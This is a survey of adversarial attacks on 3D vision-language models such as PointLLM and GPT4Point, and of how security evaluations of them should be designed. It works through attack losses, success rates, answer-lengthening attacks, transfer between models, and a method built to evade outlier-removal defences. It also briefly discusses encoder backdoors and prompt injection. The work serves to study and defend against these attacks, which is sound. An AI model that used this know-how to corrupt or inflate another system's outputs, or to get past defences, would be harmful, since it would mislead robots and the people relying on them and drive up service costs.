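# Security evaluation of 3D vision-language models: adaptive attacks, preprocessing defences, benchmarks and metrics

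## What is a 3D vision-language model, and what does it mean to attack one?

A 3D vision-language model (3D VLM) is a language model that takes a three-dimensional object or scene and a text prompt, and answers in words. The 3D input is usually a point cloud, which is an unordered set of points in space, each with three coordinates and sometimes a colour. Depth cameras and laser scanners produce point clouds directly, and software can sample them from the surfaces of digital 3D models. Given a point cloud of a mug and the question "What is this?", a 3D VLM might answer that it is a blue coffee mug with a curved handle. It can also write a longer caption or answer follow-up questions about what the mug is for.

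Small changes to the points can corrupt these answers, and a robot that plans from a false description of its surroundings can cause harm. A service that accepts 3D files from strangers lets them choose the model's input. *Infinite Babble* (Sun, Hong and colleagues, 2026) points out that an altered file can also make the answer abnormally long, which drains a robot's battery or runs up a cloud bill.

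### From 8,192 points to a sentence

*PointLLM*, by Xu, Wang and colleagues, describes an open model for single objects that has since become a common target in attack research. The model receives the blue mug as 8,192 points, each with three numbers for position and three for colour. The Point-BERT encoder turns these points into 513 feature vectors of 384 numbers each.

Point-BERT first groups the points into small patches, much as an image model cuts a picture into squares. It subtracts the position of each patch's centre from the patch's points, leaving only local shape, so a bit of rim looks the same wherever it sits on the mug. A small network then processes each point in the patch separately, and max pooling keeps only the largest value across the points in each feature channel, so the order of the points doesn't matter. Another small network encodes the centre's position, and the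 encoder adds the two results. *Point-BERT* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2021) adds one extra vector, the class token, to the sequence, and transformer layers then let all the patches exchange information. PointLLM's 513 features are consistent with 512 patches plus that token.

PointLLM's projector converts each 384-number vector to the size of the language model's word vectors (5,120 numbers in the larger version) so that the language model can use it. The projector has three linear layers with a non-linear function between them. The mug is now represented by 513 "point tokens", which come just before the user's question in the prompt. Vicuna, a language model with 7 or 13 billion parameters, processes the mixed sequence and assigns a probability to each of 32,003 vocabulary entries. The most likely entry becomes the first piece of the answer and joins the sequence, and the process repeats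 until the model produces an end-of-sequence token.

How PointLLM's parts were trained also matters to an attacker. The developers first trained the encoder with ULIP-2, a method that brings the features of a point cloud closer to those that CLIP, an image-and-text model, gives for the same object. According to the supplement to *PointLLM*, they had to train it from scratch because the original ULIP-2 code handled coordinates without colour. They then trained the projector alone on 660,000 short descriptions, and finally the projector and language model together on 70,000 more complex instructions. The encoder stayed frozen in both of these stages, so the only part of PointLLM that processes the raw points was never trained to improve the model's answers.

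Every step on this path except the choice of patches is differentiable. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients for training, can therefore also compute how the probability of the word "mug" would change if one point moved slightly to the left.

### How the encoder chooses its patches

Point-BERT picks patch centres by farthest-point sampling, a procedure that Qi, Yi and colleagues (2017), in *PointNet++*, had used for the same purpose. It starts from some point $x_{i_1}$ and repeatedly adds the point that lies farthest from everything chosen so far:

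$$i_j = \arg\max_i \; \min_{k<j} \; \|x_i - x_{i_k}\|_2$$

Scanners often sample one side of an object more densely than another, so centres drawn at random would crowd into the dense parts and might miss the mug's handle. Farthest-point sampling spreads the same number of centres over the whole shape, but a stray point far from the object is almost certain to become a centre.

The $k$ points nearest each centre then form a patch. Qi and colleagues preferred a "ball query", which takes the points within a fixed radius, up to a cap, and so keeps the region's physical size constant. Using nearest neighbours gives every patch the same number of points, but patches cover a larger region where the cloud is sparse. Point-BERT's original set-up grouped 1,024 points into 64 patches of 32. That makes 2,048 places, so a point belongs to two patches on average, though some points may belong to none.

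Both operations return a list of which points to use, and a list of indices has no useful gradient. Suppose four points lie on a line at positions 0, 4.9, 5.2 and 10, and sampling starts at 0. It picks the point at 10 next, then the one at 4.9, because that point is 4.9 from its nearest chosen point and the one at 5.2 is only 4.8 from its own. If the point at 5.2 moves to 5.05, its distance rises to 4.95 and it becomes the third centre instead. The selection stays the same as the point moves, until it switches abruptly.

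This problem is manageable when PointLLM is undefended. The gradient through the coordinates is correct as long as the lists stay the same, and an attacker can recompute the lists after every step. But the gradient doesn't account for what would happen if a point changed patches. Points in no patch get a gradient of zero, and max pooling leaves others with little gradient because only the point with the largest value counts in each channel. The problem gets worse when a defence adds more selection steps before the model, as some common filters do when they use nearest-neighbour distances to select points.

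### Other designs

*GPT4Point* (2023) starts in the same way, with 8,192 coloured points and a Point-BERT encoder. It places a Q-Former between the encoder and the language model. This small transformer extracts a compact set of language-related vectors from the encoder's features. Its developers trained the Q-Former to match point clouds with their captions, tell matching pairs from mismatched ones, and generate captions. A fully connected layer passes the result to a language model from the OPT or FlanT5 families. *On the Adversarial Robustness of 3D Large Vision-Language Models* (Liu and Cheung, 2026) attacks a version that uses an OPT model with 2.7 billion parameters, well under half the size of the smaller PointLLM. The path from points to words is differentiable except for the patch selection, which PointLLM also uses.

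Models for whole rooms break that path. *Chat-Scene* (2023) cuts the scene into objects with a pretrained detector, describes each object with separate encoders, and gives its language model a sequence of numbered objects. Its successor, *Chat-Scene++* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), uses a single network to find the objects and compute their 3D features, so a chair's features carry some information about the table next to it. It also projects each object's points onto photographs of the room and averages the image features where they land. Moving a point can therefore change which parts of a photograph enter the average without changing the photograph.

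Liu and Cheung left scene-level models out of their experiments. They explain that such models typically depend on a separate segmentation network and on features computed offline, so no meaningful gradient flows from the answer back to the raw points. These models can still have inputs that fool them, but an attacker has to find them without that gradient.

Some newer models, such as SAGE and PointTool, drop the pretrained encoder. SAGE, from *Point Cloud as a Foreign Language for Multi-modal Large Language Model* (2026), replaces continuous point features with entries from a finite codebook. Chen, Yu and colleagues introduced PointTool in *Unleashing the Value of Raw Point Clouds for 3D Understanding with LLMs* (November 2026). PointTool still forms its patches by farthest-point sampling and nearest neighbours, but it can also call tools that crop, measure or count parts of the raw cloud,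 and it uses the results in its next step. Choosing a codebook entry and calling a tool are both discrete steps, so an attack that worked smoothly on PointLLM would need changes to work on these models.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input deliberately modified to make a model fail. The idea comes from image classification, where the standard illustration is a photograph of a panda that a model labels a gibbon after a change too small to see. For point clouds, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (Naderi and Bajić, 2023) distinguishes attacks that shift points from those that add or drop them. In a shifting attack, the model receives $x+\delta$, where $x$ is the original cloud and $\delta$ lists a small displacement for every point.

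The perturbation budget limits $\delta$. Without it, an attacker could rearrange the mug's points into a chair, and "chair" would then be the right answer. Two common measures of the perturbation's size are the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single coordinate, and the $\ell_2$ norm, which is the Euclidean length of the whole displacement. Neither works if the attacker adds or drops points, because the original and altered clouds no longer match one to one. Researchers then use the Chamfer distance, which sums or averages the squared distances from each point to its nearest neighbour in the other cloud. Liu and Cheung note that imperceptible changes are harder to achieve in point clouds than in images, since small displacements visibly roughen a smooth surface.

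An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives an answer the attacker chose in advance, such as labelling a mug as a chair or producing a caption that matches a given sentence. Targeted attacks are harder, so their success rates are not directly comparable with those of untargeted attacks.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients. In the black-box setting, the attacker sees outputs at most, and must either estimate useful directions from many queries or build the attack on a different model, from which it may not transfer. Grey-box covers everything in between. For example, an attacker might have PointLLM's encoder but not its language model, which would still be fairly dangerous because the encoder processes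 the points. PointLLM's code is public, so white-box attacks are a realistic concern even if such access seems unlikely for a commercial product. A model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge is also at much less risk from one who knows less.

### Two basic attacks: PGD and C&W

Both of the standard white-box algorithms need a number that measures how wrong the model is. For a 3D VLM the natural choice is the training loss. Let $c_{\text{in}}$ be the prompt, $c$ a reference answer of $m$ tokens, and $p_\theta$ the probability that the model assigns to each next token. Then

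$$J(x+\delta, c) = -\sum_{l=1}^{m} \log p_\theta\big(c^{(l)} \mid c^{(<l)},\, x+\delta,\, c_{\text{in}}\big)$$

is small when the model finds the answer likely. An untargeted attack takes the correct caption as $c$ and pushes $J$ up, and a targeted attack takes the attacker's caption and pushes $J$ down. The fit is imperfect. $J$ scores one particular wording, so an attack can make "a blue mug" very unlikely and leave the model saying "a blue cup".

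Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Aleksander Madry and colleagues established as a standard attack in 2017, fixes the budget $\varepsilon$ in advance and looks for the worst error inside it:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} J(x+\delta, c)$$

It starts from zero or from a random displacement within the budget, and repeats one update:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(\delta_t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta J(x+\delta_t, c)\big)\Big)$$

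The gradient $\nabla_\delta J$ gives, for every coordinate of every point, the direction that increases the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so each coordinate with a non-zero gradient moves by the same step $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ then cuts any displacement larger than $\varepsilon$ back to $\varepsilon$. If the mug fits in a ball of radius 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.02, no coordinate ends up more than 0.02 from where it began. For a targeted attack, the plus sign becomes a minus. Sun and colleagues formulate their attack with a fixed $\ell_\infty$ budget of this kind, though they optimise for long answers rather than wrong ones.

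The attack of Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner (C&W) has no fixed budget. It puts distortion and error into one sum and minimises both:

$$\min_\delta \; D(x, x+\delta) + w \cdot f(x+\delta)$$

Here $D$ measures distortion and $w$ sets how much the attack cares about success. For a classifier and a target class $t$, Carlini and Wagner's usual choice of $f$ is

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

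where $Z_i$ is the model's raw score for class $i$. The inner difference is positive as long as some other class beats the target. Once the target leads by the margin $\kappa$, $f$ stops falling, and all remaining effort goes into making the change smaller. The right $w$ differs from object to object, so the attack searches for it, lowering $w$ after a success and raising it after a failure.

Liu and Cheung use the same trade-off for 3D VLMs, with the weight $\lambda$ on the other term:

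$$\min_\delta \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \lambda \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}}$$

Their distortion term combines the Chamfer distance with penalties for large or conspicuous displacements. In the version with a search, each object gets ten rounds of 100 gradient steps, and $\lambda$ increases after a round that fools the model and decreases after one that does not. Unlike in the original, the loss has no floor like $-\kappa$ when their untargeted attack lowers the probability of the correct caption. It therefore keeps rewarding further damage after the answer is already wrong, and only the search over $\lambda$ reduces the distortion.

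PGD gives a success rate at a stated budget, which makes it easy to compare two models or two defences if the budget is sensible. C&W gives the smallest successful change it finds for each object, so its success rate means little without the sizes of those changes. Both are local searches that follow a gradient from one starting point, so when either fails on the mug, a change that would fool the model may still exist elsewhere.

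## What have attacks on 3D vision-language models shown so far?

Only two published studies appear to have attacked models like PointLLM directly. Both date from 2026 and assume an attacker with full access to the weights. Liu and Cheung tried to make PointLLM and GPT4Point describe the wrong object. Sun and colleagues used an attack called Inflate3D to try to make four models write much longer answers than normal. Making the models give wrong answers was easy, but attempts to force one particular wrong answer usually failed. Many attacks that are routine against image models have no 3D counterpart yet.

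### Attacking the caption or the visual tokens

Liu and Cheung's "caption attack" computes the token loss $J$ from the previous section on either the correct caption or one the attacker chose, so it must backpropagate gradients through the entire language model.

Their "vision attack" only involves the encoder and projector. Let $f(x)$ be the visual tokens that leave the projector, which in PointLLM are the 513 point tokens. The untargeted version minimises the cosine similarity between the original tokens and the new ones:

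$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{untargeted}} = \cos\big(f(x),\, f(x+\delta)\big)$$

This similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The attack turns the mug's tokens away from their original direction, whatever words result. The targeted version uses a second object $x_{\text{tar}}$, such as a chair, and pulls the mug's tokens towards the chair's:

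$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{targeted}} = 1 - \cos\big(f(x_{\text{tar}}),\, f(x+\delta)\big)$$

An attacker therefore needs a point cloud of a chair but no caption. The loss does not depend on the user's prompt either, so the altered mug could in principle mislead PointLLM whatever the user asks about it.

### Keeping the surface smooth

If every point moved independently, the mug would end up covered in tiny spikes. Liu and Cheung borrow a remedy from HiT-ADV, an earlier attack on point-cloud classifiers. It picks keypoints in regions where a change is hard to notice but still affects the model, and then smooths the movement around them. If the weights $w_{ij}$ add up to 1, keypoint $q_j$ moves to

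$$q_j + \sum_{i} w_{ij}\,\delta_i$$

where $i$ runs over the keypoint's nearest neighbours. The sum is a weighted average of the displacements around the keypoint, and a neighbour's weight falls with its distance along a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve. Nearby points then move together, which makes a shallow dent instead of a spike. The distortion penalty also favours changes in intricate areas, such as the place where the handle joins the mug, over changes on the plain sides.

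Smoothing makes targeted attacks harder. In a separate comparison, the targeted caption attack succeeded on 8 to 15% of objects with smoothing and on 16 to 22% without it. Liu and Cheung attribute this to smoothing making points move together, which often prevents each point from moving in the direction of its own gradient.

The attack searches for the distortion weight $\lambda$ by bisection over ten rounds. The published pseudocode returns the displacement from the last round, even if that round failed and an earlier one succeeded. If the code does the same, the reported success rates may be somewhat too low.

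### Wrong answers are easy, chosen answers are hard

Liu and Cheung took 2,468 objects from ModelNet40, a set of computer-designed shapes in 40 categories, and 3,000 more varied objects from Objaverse. They kept only the objects that the model identified correctly before the attack. GPT-4 then judged whether the model's answer after the attack named the right category. For targeted attacks, they drew a random target from a different category.

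The table gives two measures of distortion with each success rate. Both use the distance from each point in one cloud to its nearest neighbour in the other. Chamfer distance averages these distances, here without squaring them. Hausdorff distance is the largest of them, so a single stray point can raise it.

| Model and attack | Dataset | Untargeted success | Chamfer / Hausdorff | Targeted success | Chamfer / Hausdorff |
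|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointLLM, vision | ModelNet40 | 85.4% | 0.018 / 0.061 | 14.1% | 0.065 / 0.225 |
| PointLLM, vision | Objaverse | 91.4% | 0.018 / 0.032 | 15.5% | 0.060 / 0.232 |
| PointLLM, caption | ModelNet40 | 82.6% | 0.038 / 0.119 | 12.1% | 0.090 / 0.258 |
| PointLLM, caption | Objaverse | 69.7% | 0.010 / 0.040 | 13.4% | 0.138 / 0.312 |
| GPT4Point, vision | ModelNet40 | 92.9% | 0.011 / 0.030 | 17.9% | 0.056 / 0.226 |
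| GPT4Point, vision | Objaverse | 93.7% | 0.040 / 0.070 | 20.0% | 0.048 / 0.194 |
| GPT4Point, caption | ModelNet40 | 91.7% | 0.031 / 0.127 | 17.1% | 0.064 / 0.212 |
| GPT4Point, caption | Objaverse | 78.2% | 0.021 / 0.056 | 20.8% | 0.058 / 0.202 |

Untargeted attacks succeeded on 70 to 94% of objects. Targeted attacks succeeded on only 12 to 21%, even though they distorted the objects more. If an object fits in a ball of radius 1, a Hausdorff distance of 0.2 or 0.3 is easy to see, and Liu and Cheung acknowledge that their targeted examples look more deformed. The search probably causes some of the extra distortion, because it loosens the constraint after every failure.

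The vision attack beat the caption attack in every untargeted comparison, most clearly on Objaverse. One likely reason is that the caption attack's loss depends on a single wording. GPT4Point also looks more fragile than PointLLM. The table alone isn't enough to establish this, because the distortions differ. But Liu and Cheung plotted attack success against surface unevenness, and GPT4Point failed more often at the same level of unevenness.

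GPT-4 scored longer captions from 0 to 100 by how many details of a reference caption they matched. PointLLM's average score fell from 46.6 to 26.4 under the vision attack and to 31.8 under the caption attack. GPT4Point's fell from 48.4 to 9.9 and 11.2, respectively.

The targeted attacks affected captions more than the success rates in the table suggest. Before any attack, the models' captions scored about 4 when compared with the caption of another, randomly chosen object. The vision and caption attacks raised this score to 7.1 and 9.6 for PointLLM, and to 17.5 and 27.7 for GPT4Point. GPT4Point scores 48.4 when its caption for an unaltered object is compared with the correct one, so 27.7 is more than half its normal score. The caption attack often got part of the chosen description into the answer, which a test that counts only exact category matches would miss.

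Liu and Cheung conclude that 3D VLMs resist targeted attacks better than 2D models do. They base this on published work in which targeted attacks on image models often succeed, and report no attack on a 2D model under the same conditions. They suggest that the 3D encoder's feature space is irregular, so small movements of the points rarely produce the features of a chosen object. In support, they found that directly changing the encoder's features produced the chosen answer far more often. But the low success rates could also come from a weak attack. For example, it is unclear from the formula whether the vision attack compares tokens one by one. If it does, it has to make the 17th patch of a mug resemble the 17th patch of a chair, even though the order of the patches has little to do with what they show.

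### Making the answer longer

Inflate3D tries to increase the computation a model needs to produce an answer. It runs 100 optimisation steps with a fixed $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1 and can move only some of the points. To choose them, it measures the magnitude of each point token's hidden state in the language model's last layer and keeps the half of the tokens with the largest values. It then selects the points in the patches that correspond to those tokens.

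This tracing is simple in PointLLM, where nearly every token corresponds to one patch. It is less clear how it works in models with a Q-Former, because each output vector can draw on many patches. Sun and colleagues describe no separate procedure for these models.

Two losses then lengthen the answer. Let $\hat p_s$ be the model's probabilities for the token at step $s$, $V$ the vocabulary, $U$ the uniform distribution over it and $H$ the entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. The dispersion loss averages the distance from $\hat p_s$ to $U$ over the answer's $S$ steps:

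$$\mathcal{L}_d = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \mathrm{KL}(\hat p_s \,\|\, U) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\big(\log|V| - H(\hat p_s)\big)$$

Minimising it makes the model less certain about every next word. The persistence loss is the average probability of the end-of-sequence token:

$$\mathcal{L}_p = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \hat p_s(\text{EOS})$$

The attack minimises the sum of the dispersion and persistence losses. When their gradients conflict, it removes the component of the dispersion gradient that opposes the persistence gradient.

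The dispersion loss accounts for most of the increase in answer length. On PointLLM with Objaverse objects, answers averaged 31.4 tokens with the persistence loss alone, 101.9 with the dispersion loss alone, and 124.3 with both. Adding the gradient correction raised the average to 127.5. A plausible explanation is that spreading probability evenly across the vocabulary also makes the model unlikely to stop. If all 32,003 entries in PointLLM's vocabulary were equally probable, the end token would have a 0.003% chance at each step.

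Sun and colleagues tested PointLLM, X-InstructBLIP, MiniGPT-3D and GreenPLM, which all take raw point clouds, on 100 objects from each dataset. The table shows average answer lengths in tokens. The last column gives the result when the attackers computed the altered cloud on PointLLM and gave it to another model.

| Model | Dataset | Clean | Direct attack | Transferred from PointLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
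| PointLLM | Objaverse | 19.8 | 127.5 | – |
| PointLLM | ModelNet40 | 14.8 | 45.9 | – |
| X-InstructBLIP | Objaverse | 16.9 | 39.0 | 19.4 |
| X-InstructBLIP | ModelNet40 | 10.0 | 32.9 | 12.8 |
| MiniGPT-3D | Objaverse | 27.8 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| MiniGPT-3D | ModelNet40 | 11.3 | 65.9 | 61.0 |
| GreenPLM | Objaverse | 16.5 | 41.5 | 46.5 |
| GreenPLM | ModelNet40 | 13.7 | 35.6 | 59.5 |

In the headline result, PointLLM's answers on Objaverse became 6.45 times as long. Energy use per answer rose from 66 to 407 joules, and response time from 0.84 to 5.65 seconds. A version of PGD with the same budget and number of steps produced answers averaging only 34.8 tokens. Across all eight combinations of model and dataset, however, the direct attack lengthened answers about 3.6-fold on average. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes a larger effect on image models, where the *Verbose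 Images* attack made answers about eight times longer on average across four models.

The averages also combine two distinct groups of results. For PointLLM on Objaverse, Sun and colleagues found that some answers stayed close to the normal length while others were very long. Answers were capped at 2,048 tokens, so five or six that reached the cap would raise the average across 100 objects from 20 tokens to about 127, even if the rest hadn't changed. The attack is therefore better understood as creating a chance of a very long answer than as slowing every request. This could still cause trouble for a service, which can't easily plan for a few requests that each use a hundred times the usual resources.

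A longer answer doesn't always take more time. MiniGPT-3D took about 6.8 seconds per object with or without the attack, though its energy use on Objaverse tripled.

Sun and colleagues' results do not fit well with their suggestion that larger models are more vulnerable and that GreenPLM's lightweight design protects it. MiniGPT-3D, which has a 2.7-billion-parameter language model, had the largest relative increase on ModelNet40. X-InstructBLIP had the smallest increase on Objaverse, although it uses the same 7-billion-parameter Vicuna as PointLLM.

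Targeting important points instead of random ones made only a small difference to answer length for single objects. On ModelNet40, the mask over important points gave 45.9 tokens and a random mask gave 42.9. The gap was wider on ScanQA, a set of questions about scanned rooms, where answers grew from 22.3 tokens to 69.3 with the random mask and 91.6 with the chosen one. Limiting the number of points had a clearer benefit. When every point could move, PointLLM's output collapsed into repeated letters and word fragments, which a simple filter could catch. With half the tokens in the mask, the answers stayed readable.

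These readable answers can also be wrong. In the published examples, the answers describe a white toy jet as a steel-grey spacecraft with life-support systems, and a dragon fruit as a shiny red apple. Sun and colleagues measured length, time and energy but not accuracy, so how often such errors occur is unknown.

### Transfer between models

Adversarial point clouds computed on PointLLM made MiniGPT-3D's answers almost as long as clouds computed on MiniGPT-3D itself did. Random noise within the same budget left answers from MiniGPT-3D and GreenPLM at 13 to 17 tokens, so noise alone doesn't explain the effect. An attacker who can download PointLLM could therefore raise the cost of running some other models without access to their weights.

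X-InstructBLIP is the exception, with answers only two or three tokens longer than normal. Sun and colleagues attribute this to its different way of connecting vision to language, and the successful transfers to weaknesses that the other models share. X-InstructBLIP has the same type of encoder and the same language model as PointLLM, and differs mainly in its Q-Former. But the attack did transfer to MiniGPT-3D, which also has a Q-Former, and to GreenPLM, which differs from PointLLM in both encoder and language model. With one source model and three targets, it's hard to say what determines whether an attack transfers.

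GreenPLM's answers on ModelNet40 averaged 59.5 tokens when the adversarial point clouds were computed on PointLLM, but only 35.6 when the attack used GreenPLM's own gradients. Full access to a model should help an attacker, so the direct attack was probably far from the worst case, and GreenPLM is less robust than its direct results suggest.

All these transfer results concern length. Liu and Cheung didn't test whether an object that fools PointLLM also fools GPT4Point, and they list transfer and black-box attacks as future work.

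### What nobody has tested yet

Most research on attacks involving scans of whole rooms has tested models that don't answer in words. In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Liu and Hu (2025) attacked seven "grounding" models, which take a scan of a room and a description such as "the red chair in the middle" and return a box around that object. The attackers could see only the returned boxes. They placed a small everyday object on a surface near the target and adjusted the object's points by trial and error. They used 100 queries to estimate each direction in which to move the points, and ran 50 rounds of adjustment.

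A single planted object, optimised on about 200 samples, worked across many rooms. When the description was of an object that was the only one of its kind in the room, the best model put its box in roughly the right place 85.8% of the time without the attack and 20.6% with it. But the attacker needs to know which object the user will ask about, because the planted object has to go next to it.

This approach needs no gradient, so it might also work on models like Chat-Scene, where gradients can't pass from the answer back to the points, but nobody seems to have tried it. The only scene-level evidence for models that answer in words is Inflate3D's test on ScanQA, and Sun and colleagues don't say which model they used.

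There appears to be no published attack on a language model that reads points from LiDAR, the laser scanning that many self-driving cars use. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes attacks that plant false points in the scan or use a laser to erase a real obstacle from it, but these target object detectors, as does *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026). *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) attacks driving models that answer questions, but it does so through images, for example by making a model mistake a red light for a green one.

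Black-box attacks are common in research on multimodal models. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) covers 65 peer-reviewed works, of which 36 assume a black-box attacker and 16 a white-box one. Images or video feature in 58 of the works and audio in 9, but point clouds aren't among the input types it counts. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) reports that altered images succeed up to 97% of the time against GPT-5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and up to 93% without querying the target model. For 3D VLMs, Inflate3D's transfer results are the only evidence on black-box attacks, and no study has built an attack from a 3D VLM's responses to repeated queries.

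Another gap is backdoor attacks, in which someone tampers with the training data so that the model misbehaves whenever a certain trigger appears. *Information Blackhole* (2026) reports that researchers have studied point-cloud backdoors mainly in classifiers. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* notes that a backdoor can also make driving models write abnormally long answers when a certain reflection appears in a camera image. No comparable test of a 3D VLM seems to exist, even though these models often reuse encoders that other groups trained. A backdoor in one encoder might carry over to every model built on it.

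It is also unclear whether a point cloud can make a 3D VLM produce harmful text. Liu and Cheung discuss toxic output as a motive, but the outputs they targeted were ordinary categories and captions of other objects. Work has started on related systems. *Extended to Reality* (2026) concerns prompt injection in 3D environments. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in the model's input. In *Tex3D*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) altered the surface textures of objects that a robot had to handle, which made it fail up to 96.7% of its tasks.

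Even for single objects, the two direct studies test only attacks that move existing points. There are no results for attacks that recolour points, add new ones or choose which ones to delete, although colour makes up half of PointLLM's input. Deletion might be worth testing first, because Sun and colleagues found that removing 10% of the points at random, with no optimisation, lengthened PointLLM's answers on Objaverse from 19.8 to 25.3 tokens. Both studies computed their attacks against undefended models and found that standard cleaning filters left much of the damage in place, but neither tried an attack designed to get past those filters.

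## What must an evaluation say about the attacker?

An evaluation must state what the attacker wanted, what the attacker could see, and how far the attacker could move the points. These assumptions form the threat model, and an attack success rate of 85% means little without them. They matter even more in a test of a defence, because a weak defence can look strong against an attacker who knows too little or is allowed to change too little.

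### What the attacker wants

An attacker may want the model to give a wrong answer, a specific answer the attacker has chosen, or a harmful answer, or to waste computation. Each goal needs its own rule for deciding whether the attack worked.

If the attacker's goal is a wrong answer, the success rule has to define which errors count. In Liu and Cheung's classification test, GPT-4 compared only the type of object and ignored colour, material and size. Under this rule, an attack that makes PointLLM call a blue mug red counts as a failure. That may be fine for a robot that sorts mugs from bowls, but a robot that has to fetch the blue mug could bring the wrong one.

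When the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, the success rate depends on which answer it is. It is probably easier to make a model call a mug a bowl than an aeroplane, so random targets, which Liu and Cheung used, and hand-picked ones can give different success rates. The reported number also has to match the attacker's goal. Liu and Hu tried to make room models put their box around the planted object, but they reported the share of boxes that still covered the right object. A box around an empty patch of floor lowers that share just as much as a box around the planted object, so the fall in accuracy doesn't show how often the attackers got the box they wanted.

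A test of whether altered point clouds produce harmful answers needs a control, because PointLLM's language model can write text without any 3D input. The evaluator should send the same request with the unaltered point cloud. If the answer is just as harmful, the alteration contributed nothing.

When an attack aims to waste computation, as Inflate3D did, the result depends on the longest answer that the operator allows. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* describes LingoLoop, an attack that traps multimodal models in repetitive text until they reach this limit but can't make them exceed it. The result also depends on who writes the prompt. Verbose-Text Induction, another attack in the survey, optimises an image and a prompt together and gets more than 10,000 tokens from one query. An attacker who controls the prompt could also ask for a very long story, so a test of altered points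 should use prompts that the attacker didn't write.

### What the attacker can see

Both studies of 3D VLMs gave the attacker the model's weights. An attacker who sees only the model's word probabilities can still tell when a small movement makes "mug" less likely, but one who sees only the text learns almost nothing from a query until the answer changes.

Liu and Hu's attackers had a similar problem, because they saw only the final box. They added random noise $\delta_t$ to the planted object and recorded $\varphi_t = 1$ if the model's box overlapped enough with the one they wanted, and $-1$ otherwise. From $n = 100$ such trials they estimated a useful direction:

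$$g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(\varphi_t-\bar\varphi)\,\delta_t$$

Here $\bar\varphi$ is the average result. The attack moves towards noise that produced the desired box and away from noise that didn't. Fifty rounds make 5,000 trials, or a million queries if each trial covers all 200 of the attackers' sample scenes. A commercial service might overlook 5,000 queries but would probably notice a million, so an evaluation has to state the total number of queries.

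An attack can be strong even with limited access to the model. *ChronoPatch* (2026) describes an attack that alters images to slow down vision-language models, using only their final responses. It increased response times by 48 to 293% on one image set, and it beat Verbose Images, which uses the model's weights, in seven of eight tests. But it needed many queries. With its first phase capped at 20,000 to 40,000 queries, depending on the model, it still achieved about 91 to 93% of the full increase in answer length.

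If the attacker builds the attack on a different model, called a surrogate, the evaluator has to say how closely the surrogate is related to the target. According to *Projector Is All You Train* (2026), PointLLM-V2 replaces Vicuna with a Llama model, but the whole PointLLM family uses the same type of encoder. An attack that transfers from PointLLM to PointLLM-V2 may therefore exploit a weakness in that type of encoder, so its success would be weak evidence about models with a different type.

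### What the attacker knows about the defence and the prompt

Whether a defence appears to work can depend on whether the attacker knows about it. *RDPA* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attacked PointNet, an early point-cloud classifier, with an attack designed to survive statistical outlier removal (SOR), a filter that deletes points lying unusually far from their neighbours. It trained a network to produce the altered points, using a loss that penalised the kind of outliers SOR removes.

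The attack fooled PointNet on 93.5% of ModelNet40 objects without a defence and on 81.4% with SOR. When Shi and colleagues left out the penalty, success against SOR fell to 57.4%. The success rate of Al-Adv, an older attack without such a penalty, dropped from 92.4% without a defence to 16.7% with SOR. An evaluator who had tried only Al-Adv would have concluded that SOR works well.

An evaluation should state whether the attacker knows that a defence exists, which defence it is, and how it is configured, such as SOR's threshold. If the defence makes random choices, it's reasonable to tell the attacker the procedure but not the random draws.

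The attacker may not know the user's prompt either. Liu and Cheung's vision attack doesn't use it, but their caption attack optimises for a particular one. They also warn that attacks on room models tend to overfit to specific questions. On PointLLM, an evaluator can easily test whether an attack works on other prompts. Xu and colleagues compiled 30 prompts that ask for a short description and 30 that ask for a detailed one, so the evaluator can compute the attack with some and measure it with others. Follow-up questions also matter because the point tokens stay in the conversation, where one altered point cloud can affect every later answer.

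### What the attacker can change

Most research on point-cloud attacks concerns moving points, where the number of points moved matters as well as the distance. Shi and colleagues moved only 36 of 1,024 points. They chose the points whose 30 nearest neighbours stretch most strongly in one direction, and these points cluster in a few small regions. A trained network moves them all in a single pass, which takes 0.03 seconds per object.

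Moving few points doesn't guarantee a small change. The Hausdorff distance was 0.095 for this attack, but only 0.020 for an older one that moved 38 points.

An attack that adds points also needs limits on the number of new points and their distance from the original cloud. *Adversarial Attack by Limited Point Cloud Surface Modifications* (Arya, Naderi and Kasaei, 2021) set both. With 25 new points within 0.05 of the cloud, the attack fooled PointNet on 36.5% of objects. Allowing 100 points at the same distance raised this to 77.6%, but keeping 25 points and doubling the distance raised it to 88.5%. With PointLLM, an evaluator should also check whether the extra points reach the model. Its training clouds have exactly 8,192 points each, and software that resamples larger clouds might discard some of the attacker's additions.

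An attacker can also delete points. In Shi and colleagues' comparison, an older attack that dropped 200 important points out of 1,024 fooled PointNet on 62.9% of objects. The budget for such an attack is the number of deleted points, since the remaining points don't move.

Colour needs a separate limit because recolouring the mug leaves every geometric distance at zero. Naderi and Bajić restrict their survey to changes in geometry, since most work on adversarial point clouds does the same.

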